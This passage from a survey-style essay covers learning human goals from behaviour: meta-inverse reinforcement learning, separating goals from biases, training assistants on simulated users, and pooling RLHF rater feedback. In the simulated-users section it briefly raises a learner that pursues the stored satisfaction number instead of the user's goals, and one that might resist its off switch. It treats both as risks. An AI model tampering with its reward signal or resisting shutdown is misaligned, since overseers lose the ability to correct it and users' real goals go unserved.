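| Method | Fetching, familiar houses | Walking, familiar houses | Fetching, new houses | Walking, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert's actions | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
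| IRL from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| IRL starting from the best average reward function | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| MandRIL before any demonstration of the new task | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |
| MandRIL after five demonstrations | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |

MandRIL outperforms learning from scratch by about ten percentage points on fetching tasks and by a small margin on walking tasks. Xu and colleagues report overall success rates in familiar houses of 77.3 percent for MandRIL and 65.4 percent for learning from scratch, but MandRIL's overall figure is inconsistent with its rates on the two kinds of task. The other rows of the table imply about equal numbers of each kind, which would put MandRIL at about 72 percent overall.

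Starting from a reward function that fits the average task was worse than starting from scratch. So data on other agents do not automatically help, and it matters that MandRIL chooses a starting point that can adapt quickly.

### Inferring a hidden context

MandRIL requires demonstrations grouped by task and a model of how actions change states. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduces PEMIRL, a method that requires neither. PEMIRL represents whatever differs between tasks, such as the position of the goal, by a hidden variable m. One network estimates m from a demonstration, a second assigns a reward to each state and action given that m, and a third provides a policy.

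During training, the policy acts with the guessed m and learns to earn reward while staying random. The reward network learns to tell the policy's actions from the expert's. It could do this without using m, so the training objective also favours reward functions that lead to behaviour that lets the first network recover m. After training, one demonstration of a new task is enough to produce a reward function.

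On four simulated control tasks, PEMIRL did about as well as methods that copy behaviour without learning a reward function. Its reward function helped when the environment changed. In one test, Yu and colleagues moved the barrier in a maze to the other side after the demonstration. The expert scored −5.4 in the changed maze, and a new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward function scored −9.0. Policies that had learned to copy the expert, including PEMIRL's own, scored about −29 because they still headed for the old gap. In another test, the researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". The expert scored 331, a policy trained on PEMIRL's reward function scored 153, and all the others scored below zero.

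This is good evidence that PEMIRL had inferred where the expert was going. But the experts were programs that Yu and colleagues had trained to maximise the true reward, so the assumed planner was close to correct.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends the approach to large crowds in which each agent's reward depends on what the others do.

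Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, object that methods like PEMIRL have to practise in the environments of all the training tasks. Recordings of robots cleaning many differently furnished rooms may exist, but rebuilding the rooms is hard. Their method needs only the recordings and practice on the new task. It rewards the agent both for actions that resemble the expert's and for moving closer to states the expert visits. On nine navigation and manipulation tasks it succeeded 81.2 percent of the time, against 11.0 percent for PEMIRL. Liu and Zhang attribute the gap to the resources PEMIRL's training needs, given a fixed budget.

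Increasing the variety of training from two related tasks to four improved the robot's performance at stacking blocks, but going from four to eight did not. In a lever-pulling task, extra variety made almost no difference. The method is closer to imitation than to inferring goals, since part of its reward is for doing what the expert does, as in the greedy decomposition. Imitation is adequate for a task like opening a door, provided the experts do it well.

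Cai and colleagues use MandRIL's two kinds of update to predict which of two chatbot responses a user will prefer. Each user's reward function is a weighted sum of two functions that all users share. The inner update changes only that user's weights, and the outer update changes the starting weights and the shared functions, with more emphasis on users whom the model predicts badly. They tested the method on 1,287 people with about six conversations each. It predicted 65.3 percent of preferences correctly, compared with 64.4 percent for one model fitted to everyone. Part of this small gain came from a better underlying language model, since the method scored 64.9 percent with the older one that most of the competing methods used. When they trained each user's weights separately, without a learned starting point, accuracy fell to 63.1 percent, which is lower than that of the single model fitted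 to everyone.

### What the population teaches and what the designer fixes

These methods learn from the population which goals are common, so they can work with few demonstrations. Unlike Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn the planner behind the likelihood, they assume a fixed one, except that Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's first model learns a reliability parameter. Choi and Kim assume a Boltzmann planner, Xu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues assume a maximum-entropy planner, and Cai and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry rule.

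In *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, Li and Burdick (2017) assume that a person has a basic reward function, such as a dislike of certain postures, and changes it as little as possible for each task. Sharing this function between tasks made inferences much more accurate for simulated agents crossing hilly terrain. They then studied patients with spinal cord injuries, who sat on a force plate and leaned in the directions that a physician called out. Correlations between the inferred reward function and the ideal one for the instruction ranged from −0.39 to 0.50, and 41 of the 100 were negative.

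The patients were presumably trying to do as the physician asked. Sparse data may explain some of the poor results. But Li and Burdick's planner assumes that patients choose better movements more often and carry out every movement exactly as chosen. Under these assumptions, if a patient physically fails to lean the way she intends, the failure can only count as evidence that she didn't much want to lean that way.

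### A bias that everyone shares

An observer could avoid fixing the planner by treating its bias as one more unknown and estimating it from the population. A simple example shows how far this gets. Many students each hand in a paper y days after its deadline. Student i wants to finish r_i days after the deadline, and all students overrun their plans by the same b days, so

y_i = r_i + b

The r_i vary around a population average μ with variance 1. The observer's prior is that μ and b are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The table shows the posterior estimates and their standard deviations when the average lateness is 2 days.

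| Students observed | μ + b | b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 ± 0.82 | 0.67 ± 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.90 ± 0.31 | 0.95 ± 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.99 ± 0.10 | 1.00 ± 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.71 |

The sum becomes as precise as anyone could want, while the estimate of b stops improving after the first hundred students. With unlimited data, the observer knows that μ = 2 − b and nothing more. The prior density along that line is proportional to

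exp(−b²/2 − (2 − b)²/2) ∝ exp(−(b − 1)²)

This is a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of one half, so its standard deviation is 0.71.

The even split between goal and bias comes from giving μ and b the same prior variance, not from the data. If the prior variance of b were 4, the estimated bias would be 1.6 days, with a standard deviation of 0.89. If it were 0.25, the estimate would be 0.4 days, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Assuming an unbiased planner amounts to setting this variance to zero, which makes the observer certain that the average student wants to be two days late.

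Some comparisons between students don't depend on b. For example, a student who is five days late wants to finish two days later than one who is three days late. But a mistake about b shifts every inferred goal by the same amount, so an assistant that used those goals to schedule reminders for ten thousand students would mistime every one.

### Biases that differ from person to person

Now suppose that each student has her own bias b_i, unrelated to her goal, and that the observer assumes these biases average zero. This assumption settles the average goal at 2 days. The spread of lateness then determines only the sum

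variance of goals + variance of biases

If lateness has a variance of 4, goals could have a variance of 3 and biases 1, or the other way round. The split affects what we infer about individuals. If a student hands in her paper four days late, which is two days later than average, the best estimate is that she wanted to be 3.5 days late in the first case and 2.5 in the second. Data from a million more students would give a more precise estimate of the total variance, but wouldn't show how much of it comes from goals and how much from biases.

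Several papers from each student would show how much her lateness varies from one paper to the next, and the observer could treat that variation as noise. But her average lateness would still reflect both a stable goal and a stable bias.

The shape of the distribution of lateness can sometimes separate goals from errors, if the observer makes further assumptions. Suppose that goals are spread symmetrically and that errors can only cause delay, following an exponential distribution with mean m. All the skew in lateness then comes from the errors. The average cubed deviation from the mean equals 2m³, so a value of 2 would imply an average error of one day. Under these assumptions, a larger population does make the estimate of the bias more precise. However, an observer who assumed that errors were symmetrical and that a few students don't care about deadlines would attribute the same skew to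 the students' goals.

### Bayesian updating without identification

These results are instances of a general fact about Bayesian inference. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) states that, conditional on the parameters the data identify, the remaining parameters have the same distribution before and after seeing the data. For the students, the data identify μ + b. Once the data show that this sum is 2, the observer's beliefs about b are the same as if she had been told the sum without seeing the data.

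The estimate of the bias b moved from 0 ± 1 to 1 ± 0.71, even though the data do not identify b. Florens and Simoni explain that data can change beliefs about an unidentified parameter if the prior links it to an identified one. Once the identified parameter is known, more data do not change those beliefs any further.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, points out that Bayesian analysis is always possible with a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to 1). But there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because the data leave beliefs about some quantities completely unchanged. In the students' case, μ − b is such a quantity. Its distribution has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2 both before any data arrive and after ten thousand students.

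If two decompositions predict the same behaviour, observing that behaviour doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. An observer who initially believes it is 99 times as likely that people pursue their goals as that they act against them will still believe this after watching everyone on Earth.

Data from a population can sometimes identify a parameter that seems impossible to identify from one individual. Florens and Simoni prove this for certain flexible models in which the parameter describes how individuals vary, since enough individuals reveal the distribution they came from. In the same way, a hierarchical model can learn the average and spread of tastes when the planner is known. Population data doesn't help identify b, because the average goal can always offset it.

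### The case for population priors

Statisticians disagree about how much of a problem this is. Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach", because a proper prior always yields a well-defined posterior. San Martín and González (2010) cite his sentence as a prime example of the controversy. For the students, 1 ± 0.71 is a coherent answer, and the ± 0.71 shows how much remains unknown.

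Defenders of population priors also point out that a learner with little data has to assume something. Xu and colleagues note that earlier methods relied on hand-chosen features, which are themselves a strong prior. A prior learned from related tasks at least comes from evidence. Choi and Kim add that a Bayesian method lets the observer use what she already knows about people's goals, and returns a distribution over reward functions instead of a single estimate. Florens and Simoni say that the sampling algorithms often work better on the unidentified model than on one with extra restrictions.

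Keeping uncertainty explicit matters most when someone has to act. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which infers how much agents care about one another, argues that Bayesian methods are a principled way to represent uncertainty about rewards. Its main method infers a distribution over policies, then works out what each policy implies about rewards, so uncertainty about the agents' behaviour carries over to the inferred rewards.

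This defence is convincing for a model that puts a distribution on the bias as well as on the goals. It is weaker for MandRIL, PEMIRL and the other methods with a fixed planner, because any uncertainty they report covers only the goals and shrinks as data accumulate, even if the planner is wrong.

An observer who treats b as uncertain can also calculate the value of learning more about it. Suppose the observer learns from one student's diary when she meant to finish, with a standard error of half a day. Because all the students share b, this entry would reduce the standard deviation of every student's inferred goal from 0.71 days to 0.41 days or less. If the students had unrelated biases, the entry would improve the estimate of that student's goal but barely improve the others.

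## Training on simulated agents whose goals are known

The student's diary was useful because it let the observer match a goal to the behaviour it produced. But diaries are scarce, and people can be wrong about themselves even in private. A programmer who writes a simulated student knows exactly when the student intends to finish, and can create a million more almost as easily.

One proposal for teaching human values to an AI system relies on this. Nobody can write down what people value in enough detail to program it. Nobody could write down what makes a strong position in the board game Go either, but a neural network learned to beat the best players, because every finished game has a clear winner and the network could practise. A real person's life comes with no such score, but a simulated person's does. The training would go as follows:

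1. Put the learner in a virtual world with a simulated user whose reward function it cannot see.
2. Let it watch the user, interact with her and act on her behalf.
3. Score it by how well the outcome fulfils the reward function that the user had at the start.
4. Repeat this with a great many users and worlds, then let the learner work out what real people want.

Step 3 uses the user's initial reward function because a learner could otherwise raise its score by changing what she wants. It rewards the learner for fulfilling her goals rather than just predicting them, so that the learner does not gain from harmful experiments on her. Supporters hope that the learner would neither press its own off switch nor stop others from pressing it, since few users would want it to do either.

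### The designer's mixture becomes the prior

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only a policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward function. Their result does not apply during training here, because the designer supplies the reward function of every simulated user. The learner can connect behaviour to goals by studying examples labelled with their goals. Shah and colleagues' method with known rewards also uses such examples.

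With unlimited practice, an ideal learner would acquire these probabilities:

P(R | π) = (share of simulated users with reward function R and policy π) / (share of simulated users with policy π)

Both shares depend on which goals and planners the designer combined. This prior therefore reflects what the designer believes about people, while a population prior learned from real behaviour at least reflects what real people do.

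Suppose that 1,000 simulated people smoke on 88 percent of evenings and say that they want to quit. For 800 of them, a cigarette is worth 2 units, and they say this only out of politeness. The other 200 do want to quit but discount hyperbolically, and a cigarette is worth −6 units to them. A learner trained on these people will assign a 20 percent probability that a real person who behaves the same way wants to quit. Bringing that person a cigarette then has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4, so the learner brings one. If the designer had made 300 of the 1,000 want to quit, the expected value would have been −0.4, and the learner would not have brought one. Each learner would get the best possible average score in its own training.

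Critics of the proposal argue that if no simulated user has an unwanted addiction, the learner will infer that smokers want to smoke and like to complain about it, and nothing a smoker does could change that inference.

The designer also has to choose the labels. A simulated hyperbolic discounter prefers, ten days ahead, not to smoke on a given evening, but prefers to smoke when that evening comes. The designer could record either preference as the agent's reward function without changing the agent's behaviour.

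Letting the learner ask questions does not avoid these choices. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as

(expected value of the best action after hearing the answer) − (expected value of the best action now)

With 200 unwilling smokers among the 1,000 simulated ones, the best action now is worth 0.4. If everyone answered honestly, the learner would bring cigarettes only to those who wanted them, which is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the question would be worth 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. But all 1,000 say they want to quit, so the question is worth nothing. How a simulated user answers questions is part of the planner that the designer wrote for her.

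### Networks that learn to predict other agents

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) was an early demonstration that real networks absorb their training population in this way. Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. One part of the paper's network summarises what an agent did in past episodes, and another summarises what the agent has done so far in the current one. A third part combines the two summaries with the present scene to predict what the agent will do next.

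In the simplest experiment, each agent chose among five actions at random, with its own fixed probabilities. In one population, nearly every agent strongly favored one action, such as stepping left. In another, the agents spread their choices more evenly. After seeing an agent step left once, an ideal observer using Bayes' rule would expect it to do so again with a probability of 96 percent in the first population and 25 percent in the second. The networks came close to the ideal predictions for the population they had trained on, and did worse on agents from other populations.

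Another experiment resembles the case of the walkers and the pond. Agents walked to one of four objects by the best route, but for a fifth of the agents, the researchers penalised every step so heavily that they generally went to the nearest object. After one long walk to a distant object, the network predicted that the agent would seek the same object again, whereas after one short walk it predicted that the agent would again take something nearby.

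This seems sensible, but the strength of the second inference depends on how many costly-step agents the researchers included. Suppose these agents always take the nearest object, and the other agents' favourite is nearest a quarter of the time. An agent that takes the nearest object then has a 50 percent chance of being a costly-step agent, given that they make up 20 percent of the population. If they had made up 2 percent, the chance would have been 8 percent.

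The network could also predict these agents' behaviour without identifying why they stay close to where they start. Rabinowitz and colleagues gave them a reward function that penalises walking, but a planner biased towards nearby objects could produce the same paths.

Some agents in a later experiment could not see the maze. Each had a favourite object, but its behaviour could not show which one, so the network's estimate stayed at the prior. The network did learn that agents with limited sight can be mistaken. If an agent's favourite object moved while out of view, the network predicted that the agent would head for the old location. To get the network to output these beliefs explicitly, the researchers had to train it on the agents' own reports of their beliefs. They acknowledge that an observer of real people would not have such full access.

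*A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) proposes that the observer begin by simulating itself and then improve its model of others through feedback on its predictions. The observer's own mind would then replace the designer's mixture as the starting point. This feedback could correct many errors, but not one that confuses a goal with a bias and leaves the predictions unchanged.

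Rabinowitz and colleagues scored their network on its predictions and used no human subjects. In one of the harder experiments, they tested it on 120 new agents, but those agents had the same three designs as the 120 in the training set.

### Wider variety and adversarial training

Supporters of the proposal answer the smoker objection by saying that the designer should simulate a wide variety of users, including addicts. They also suggest adversarial training, in which a second system searches for users whose goals the learner infers incorrectly.

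Simulating a variety of agents helps the learner consider hypotheses it would otherwise miss. It may also help the learner notice behaviour that distinguishes one kind of agent from another. If simulated addicts refuse to order cigarettes ten days ahead and simulated enthusiasts don't, a learner trained on both will use a real smoker's orders as evidence of which kind they are. But adding a kind of user to the simulation does not show how many real people are of that kind.

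Training on too wide a variety of planners would be useless. If the designer drew planners at random from all the possible ones, even a perfectly trained learner would treat all planners as equally likely, and so would learn nothing about anyone's goals from behaviour. The designer therefore has to leave some planners out, but cannot tell from behaviour which ones.

An adversary does not supply the missing information either. Suppose it picks the smokers on whom the learner loses most, compared with the learner's best possible choice. If the learner brings a cigarette with probability x, it loses 2(1 − x) on average with an enthusiast and 6x with an addict. Its worst-case loss is smallest at x = 1/4, where it loses 1.5 units with either smoker. That may be a reasonable compromise for a designer who has no idea how common unwanted addiction is, but adversarial training would lead to it whether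 every real smoker wanted to quit or none did. If the adversary could use any planner and any reward function, the worst-case bound of Everitt and colleagues would apply again, and every policy would risk at least half the maximum loss.

### People who match no simulated user

Real people will not match any simulated user exactly. For a policy that no simulated user follows, the formula for the ideal learner divides zero by zero. A trained network will still produce an answer, but the answer depends on which simulated users it treats as similar to the person.

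In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) study a related problem, in which a learner gets people's ratings of some actions and has to predict their ratings of others. In their mathematical model, the prediction is a weighted sum of the known ratings, with weights that depend on how similar the learner judges the actions to be. They show for simple cases that the prediction error grows as the learner's similarity judgements depart from people's. In their experiments, learners with more human-like similarity judgements learned human values faster and took fewer harmful actions while learning.

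We can apply the same model to smokers. Suppose the learner has been trained on one simulated enthusiast, for whom a cigarette is worth 2, and one simulated addict, for whom it is worth −6, and treats the two as unrelated. If it rates a real smoker's similarity to them at 0.9 and 0.2, it predicts that a cigarette is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.6 to her. With similarities of 0.6 and 0.5, it predicts −1.8. The sign of the prediction could depend on whether the network gives more weight to how often she smokes or to how often she throws away a full packet.

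The learner may also acquire the wrong goal in training. The simulated user's satisfaction is a number in a computer's memory. A learner that aims to help users will behave identically to one that aims to make this number large, as long as neither can change the number directly. The designer therefore cannot tell from high training scores which of the two they have built, just as the learner has difficulty inferring a smoker's goals from the smoker's behaviour.

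### Tests with people

Several recent projects have trained assistants with simulated users and then tested them with people. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that could not see the plan to help a player build a house in the video game Minecraft. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used more than a million choices by simulated users to train a chatbot that adapts to a new user after seeing a few of their choices between answers. Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant to ask about details missing from a request for a picture.

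In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one chatbot with different user simulators to find out which kind prepares an assistant best. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. For another, they first trained the language model to imitate what real users had typed.

| Project | Result with simulated users | Result with people | What the human test measured |
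|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Player needs 179 building actions instead of 245 | Significantly fewer actions; helpfulness rated 3.1 out of 5 (human expert: 4.0) | Progress on an assigned house, and ratings |
| Singh and colleagues | Beats an unpersonalised model 87% of the time | Wins about 70% of the time | Choices between answers |
| Suh and colleagues, role-played users | Score rises from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 | Beats the untrained chatbot 50.6% of the time | Choices between answers |
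| Suh and colleagues, users imitating real ones | Score rises from 60.9 to 82.5 out of 100 | Beats the untrained chatbot 58.1% of the time | Choices between answers |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | Recovers 78.2% of missing details instead of 27.7% | Questions improve similarity to the target picture by 0.016 instead of 0.0085 | Match to an assigned picture |

Skills learned from simulated users can transfer to people, but a high score in simulation is weak evidence that they have. The chatbot trained with role-played users gained 20 points with its training partner, but the people who tried it could hardly tell it from the untrained chatbot.

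How well an assistant trained with simulated users works with people depends heavily on whether those users make the mistakes that people make. Banerjee and colleagues note that agents trained only with copies of themselves, without human biases, cooperate poorly with people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a human player building a house. After ten minutes, real players had finished 80 percent of the house. A model that only maximised reward had finished all of it but predicted people's actions poorly. A model that imitated recordings of five people predicted those actions much better but had finished only 41 percent. The researchers trained their final assistant with a model that combined imitation with planning towards the goal and had finished 75 percent.

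They could build that model because every player they recorded had a plan of the house to follow, so a block in the wrong place was a mistake rather than a preference. Recordings of smokers come with no such record of what the person was trying to do, so we can't tell in the same way whether smoking is a mistake or a preference.

Singh and colleagues tested the case for variety using a method from robotics called domain randomisation, which trains a system in so many varied simulations that the real world resembles one more variation. Their simulated users had 1,500 different descriptions. They found that the users had to be consistent as well as diverse. Where a description left a preference open, a language model picked one at random and added it. This reduced the randomness of the users' choices from 0.64 to 0.13 nats (a fair coin toss has 0.69). The researchers also regenerated data when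 users disagreed with one another too much.

These steps probably made the training more effective, but they built in the assumption that people know what they want and choose accordingly. That assumption does little harm with travel tips and recipes. It might do more with questions about values, which Singh and colleagues deliberately left out. Some of the 70 percent may also reflect better answers in general. When simulated users judged, a model given ordinary preference training won 72.4 percent of comparisons with the same starting model, but the human study did not include it.

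*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) treats the prior as a benefit. It uses simulated people to give an assistant a general picture of a population's preferences before it meets its first user, without collecting any records from real ones. Experiments by Suh and colleagues suggest that leaving out real records makes an assistant worse. On a benchmark of real users' requests, a chatbot trained with role-played users who had varied personality traits, such as impatience, won only 51.0 percent of comparisons (±2.8 points) against one whose role-played users merely opened with a real person's first message. It lost 58.5 percent of comparisons to a chatbot trained with imitations of real users. Using a larger language model to role-play the users made no significant difference, but using a larger model trained on real conversations did help.

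Real data improved the simulated users more than invented variety did, but it provided evidence of how people type rather than of what their goals were. Suh and colleagues gave each simulated user a goal by having a language model read a real conversation and summarise what the person was trying to achieve. Any mistake that model makes about people's goals becomes part of the training.

An error in the simulated planner need not ruin the result. Some of the simulated users in the picture experiment ran out of patience after a random number of questions, however good the questions were. Real people answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the untrained one, perhaps because they stopped once they felt they had said enough. The trained assistant still helped them, and training with impatient users had no clear advantage even in simulation. Misjudging when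 people will stop answering is fairly harmless because it does not reverse what their answers mean.

The tests with assigned houses and pictures are the most informative about goals, since the researchers knew what each participant was trying to produce. But the participants had no cravings that conflicted with those goals, as a smoker might. Suh and colleagues assigned each participant a kind of writing at random, such as a blog post, but let them choose the specific task from a list, which is a little closer to having a goal of one's own. The researchers then recorded which answer each participant preferred, but people can prefer an answer that serves them badly. A comparable test on smokers would require researchers to already know the participants' real wishes from a source other than the simulation.

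## Pooling feedback from many human raters

Most chatbots learn what people value from raters' choices, with no separate record of what the raters actually want. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which response they pick. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that this procedure assumes that each person has a preference between the responses, that the comparison captures it, and that pooling the comparisons recovers the true signal when raters disagree.

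### One reward function for everyone

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry rule. Let wᵢ be the response that the rater picked in comparison i, and lᵢ the one she rejected. The probability of the whole dataset under a reward function r is then

L(r) = ∏ᵢ 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(wᵢ) − r(lᵢ)]))

Training looks for the r that makes this product as large as possible. The formula does not mention who made each comparison. A version that did would give each rater h her own reward function and her own reliability:

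P(h picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₕ[rₕ(A) − rₕ(B)]))

The standard version sets rₕ = r and αₕ = 1 for every rater. The value 1 only fixes the scale of the rewards, but using the same value for all raters assumes they are equally reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, calls this homogeneous feedback and describes variants that estimate a separate reliability for each rater.

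The choices determine only the product of αₕ and rₕ, as they did for Anna, Ben and Carla, so developers have to decide whether to treat disagreement as error or as a difference in taste.

### Raters who err about a common truth

Statisticians worked out the model for mistaken raters long before chatbots existed. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often observers make errors in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. In their model, each question has a true answer k, and rater m gives answer xₘ with a probability that depends only on k:

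P(x₁, …, x_M) = Σₖ P(truth = k) · ∏ₘ P(rater m answers xₘ | truth = k)

One algorithm for pooling raters' answers alternates between guessing the true answers, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate, and re-estimating each rater's error rates from those guesses.

A small case shows how this can work without an answer key. Three raters judge which of two answers to each of many medical questions is correct. Rater m is right with probability aₘ, whichever answer is correct, and the raters' errors are independent. Let cₘ = 2aₘ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who guesses. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

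2 · P(raters 1 and 2 agree) − 1 = c₁c₂

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of questions, raters 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and raters 2 and 3 on 62 percent. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

Two solutions fit the data exactly. In the first, c₁ is 0.8 and the raters are right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time. In the second, c₁ is −0.8, the raters are right 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time, and every answer the algorithm labels true is false.

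A rater's accuracy can't be determined from her answers alone, but three raters' answers determine everyone's accuracy except for one sign that they all share. With more than two possible answers, the remaining ambiguity is a relabelling of the answers. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) prove in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* that agreement between pairs of raters can identify the error rates up to such a relabelling if, for each answer, some rater rarely gives it wrongly. We don't need to know who these raters are, as long as they have judged some of the same questions as the others.

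Researchers decide which labels are correct by assuming that raters do better than chance. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) assumes that workers at worst answer at random, citing observations on crowdsourcing platforms. This is reasonable for tasks such as labelling photographs, where somebody can check a sample of the answers, but nobody can do that when raters judge which of two poems is better.

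*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to preferences between chatbot responses. It estimates each rater's error rates together with the "true" preference for each pair, and explicitly assumes that a "latent true preference exists."

Suppose instead that seven of ten raters like concise answers and three like detailed ones, and that everyone makes a mistake 10 percent of the time. A model of this kind will fit the data well by giving the majority an accuracy of 90 percent and the minority 10 percent. A rater who is wrong 90 percent of the time is informative, so the model counts each of the minority's votes for a detailed answer as evidence for the concise one, which is worse for the minority than having their votes ignored.

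Developers have treated agreement differently. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two 2022 projects. Ouyang and colleagues screened raters partly by agreement, while researchers at Anthropic mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and removed only a few whose work was very poor.

### What pooled training aggregates

Even if raters want different things, the standard method returns a single reward function. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what that function represents. It defines *hidden context* as anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater is, what instructions she received, and any irrationality in her judgement.

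When the data cover all pairs of responses equally, Bradley–Terry training provably ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a measure from voting theory that averages a response's probability of winning against each of the others. The ranking can therefore depend on responses that no rater ranks first. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank a short answer first, a long one second and a muddled one third, while the other 40 percent rank the long one first, the muddled one second and the short one third. The long answer ranks highest, with a Borda count of 0.7 against 0.6 for the short one, but if the muddled answer were removed, the short answer would rank highest.

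| Answer | Wins against short | Wins against long | Wins against muddled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Muddled | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks the long answer highest, although most raters prefer the short one. If the developers leave the muddled answer out of the comparisons, the model ranks the short answer first. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters who understand this way of combining preferences can gain by misreporting their own.

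Pooled data can show that raters want different things. If three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Raters who shared a reward function and each picked the better answer more than half the time could not produce such a cycle. But most disagreement does not produce a cycle. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) studies when a Bradley–Terry model can represent pooled choices.

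A developer might want the response with the highest average value to users. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to university. Most of its users are well off and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. If 80 percent of users lose 1 unit from seeing this information and 20 percent gain 10, it is worth 1.2 units on average, but a reward model trained on their choices will score responses higher when they leave it out.

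Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from anonymous comparisons. They also note that pooled training does rank responses by average value if the hidden influences vary in the same way for every response and independently between responses. Ordinary carelessness might come close to meeting this condition, but income and the grant do not.

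Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. They assume that each user follows the Bradley–Terry rule with the same reliability β and values responses between 0 and 1. If each user makes only one comparison, then for any method there is a population in which the best response is worth at least

(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

times as much on average as what the method delivers. For β = 5 the ratio is about 2.5. For large β, standard RLHF can do about twice as badly as this bound, and far worse when developers also keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour, as they usually do. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues show that a different training method comes close to the bound even with that restriction.

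### One comparison per person

Large datasets often contain very little about each person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites an early dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. It contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that one comparison per person does not identify the distribution of tastes, however many people take part. If half the users like long answers and half dislike them equally strongly, pooled choices between long and short answers split 50-50, just as if nobody cared about length. Opposing tastes also partly cancel when the groups are unequal. If 60 percent like long answers and 40 percent dislike them equally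 strongly, the pooled choices are the same as if 20 percent liked them and 80 percent didn't care.

Offering each person three responses can remove this ambiguity. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer are worth −2, 0 and 2 to half the users, and 2, 0 and −2 to the other half, and each user follows the Boltzmann rule with α = 1. Because each half prefers one of the extremes, only 12 percent of users choose the medium answer, compared with 33 percent if nobody cared about length.

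Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from economists who study mixtures of tastes. The theorem assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that those features vary enough between responses, and that people's tastes are unrelated to which responses they see. Without such variation, choices among three options may not be enough to identify people's tastes. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) gives an example with four fixed options, where two different pairs of equally sized groups make exactly the same choices from every set of three.

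Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users who each had one of three personalities and made one choice. The second personality was the exact opposite of the first. Their algorithm alternates between estimating each user's type and training a language model for each type. The table shows how often the best model for each personality preferred the response that a user with that personality would choose.

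| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Types learned from choices between two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Types learned from choices among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Types known in advance, with more data | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Adding a third option improved results for the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but closed only a small part of the gap to models that were given each user's type. The theorem assumes unlimited data and does not guarantee that a particular algorithm will find the answer.

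As with the diners in the canteen, the raters' choices can show that there are two opposed groups, but not that both groups choose what they want.

### Asking the same person again

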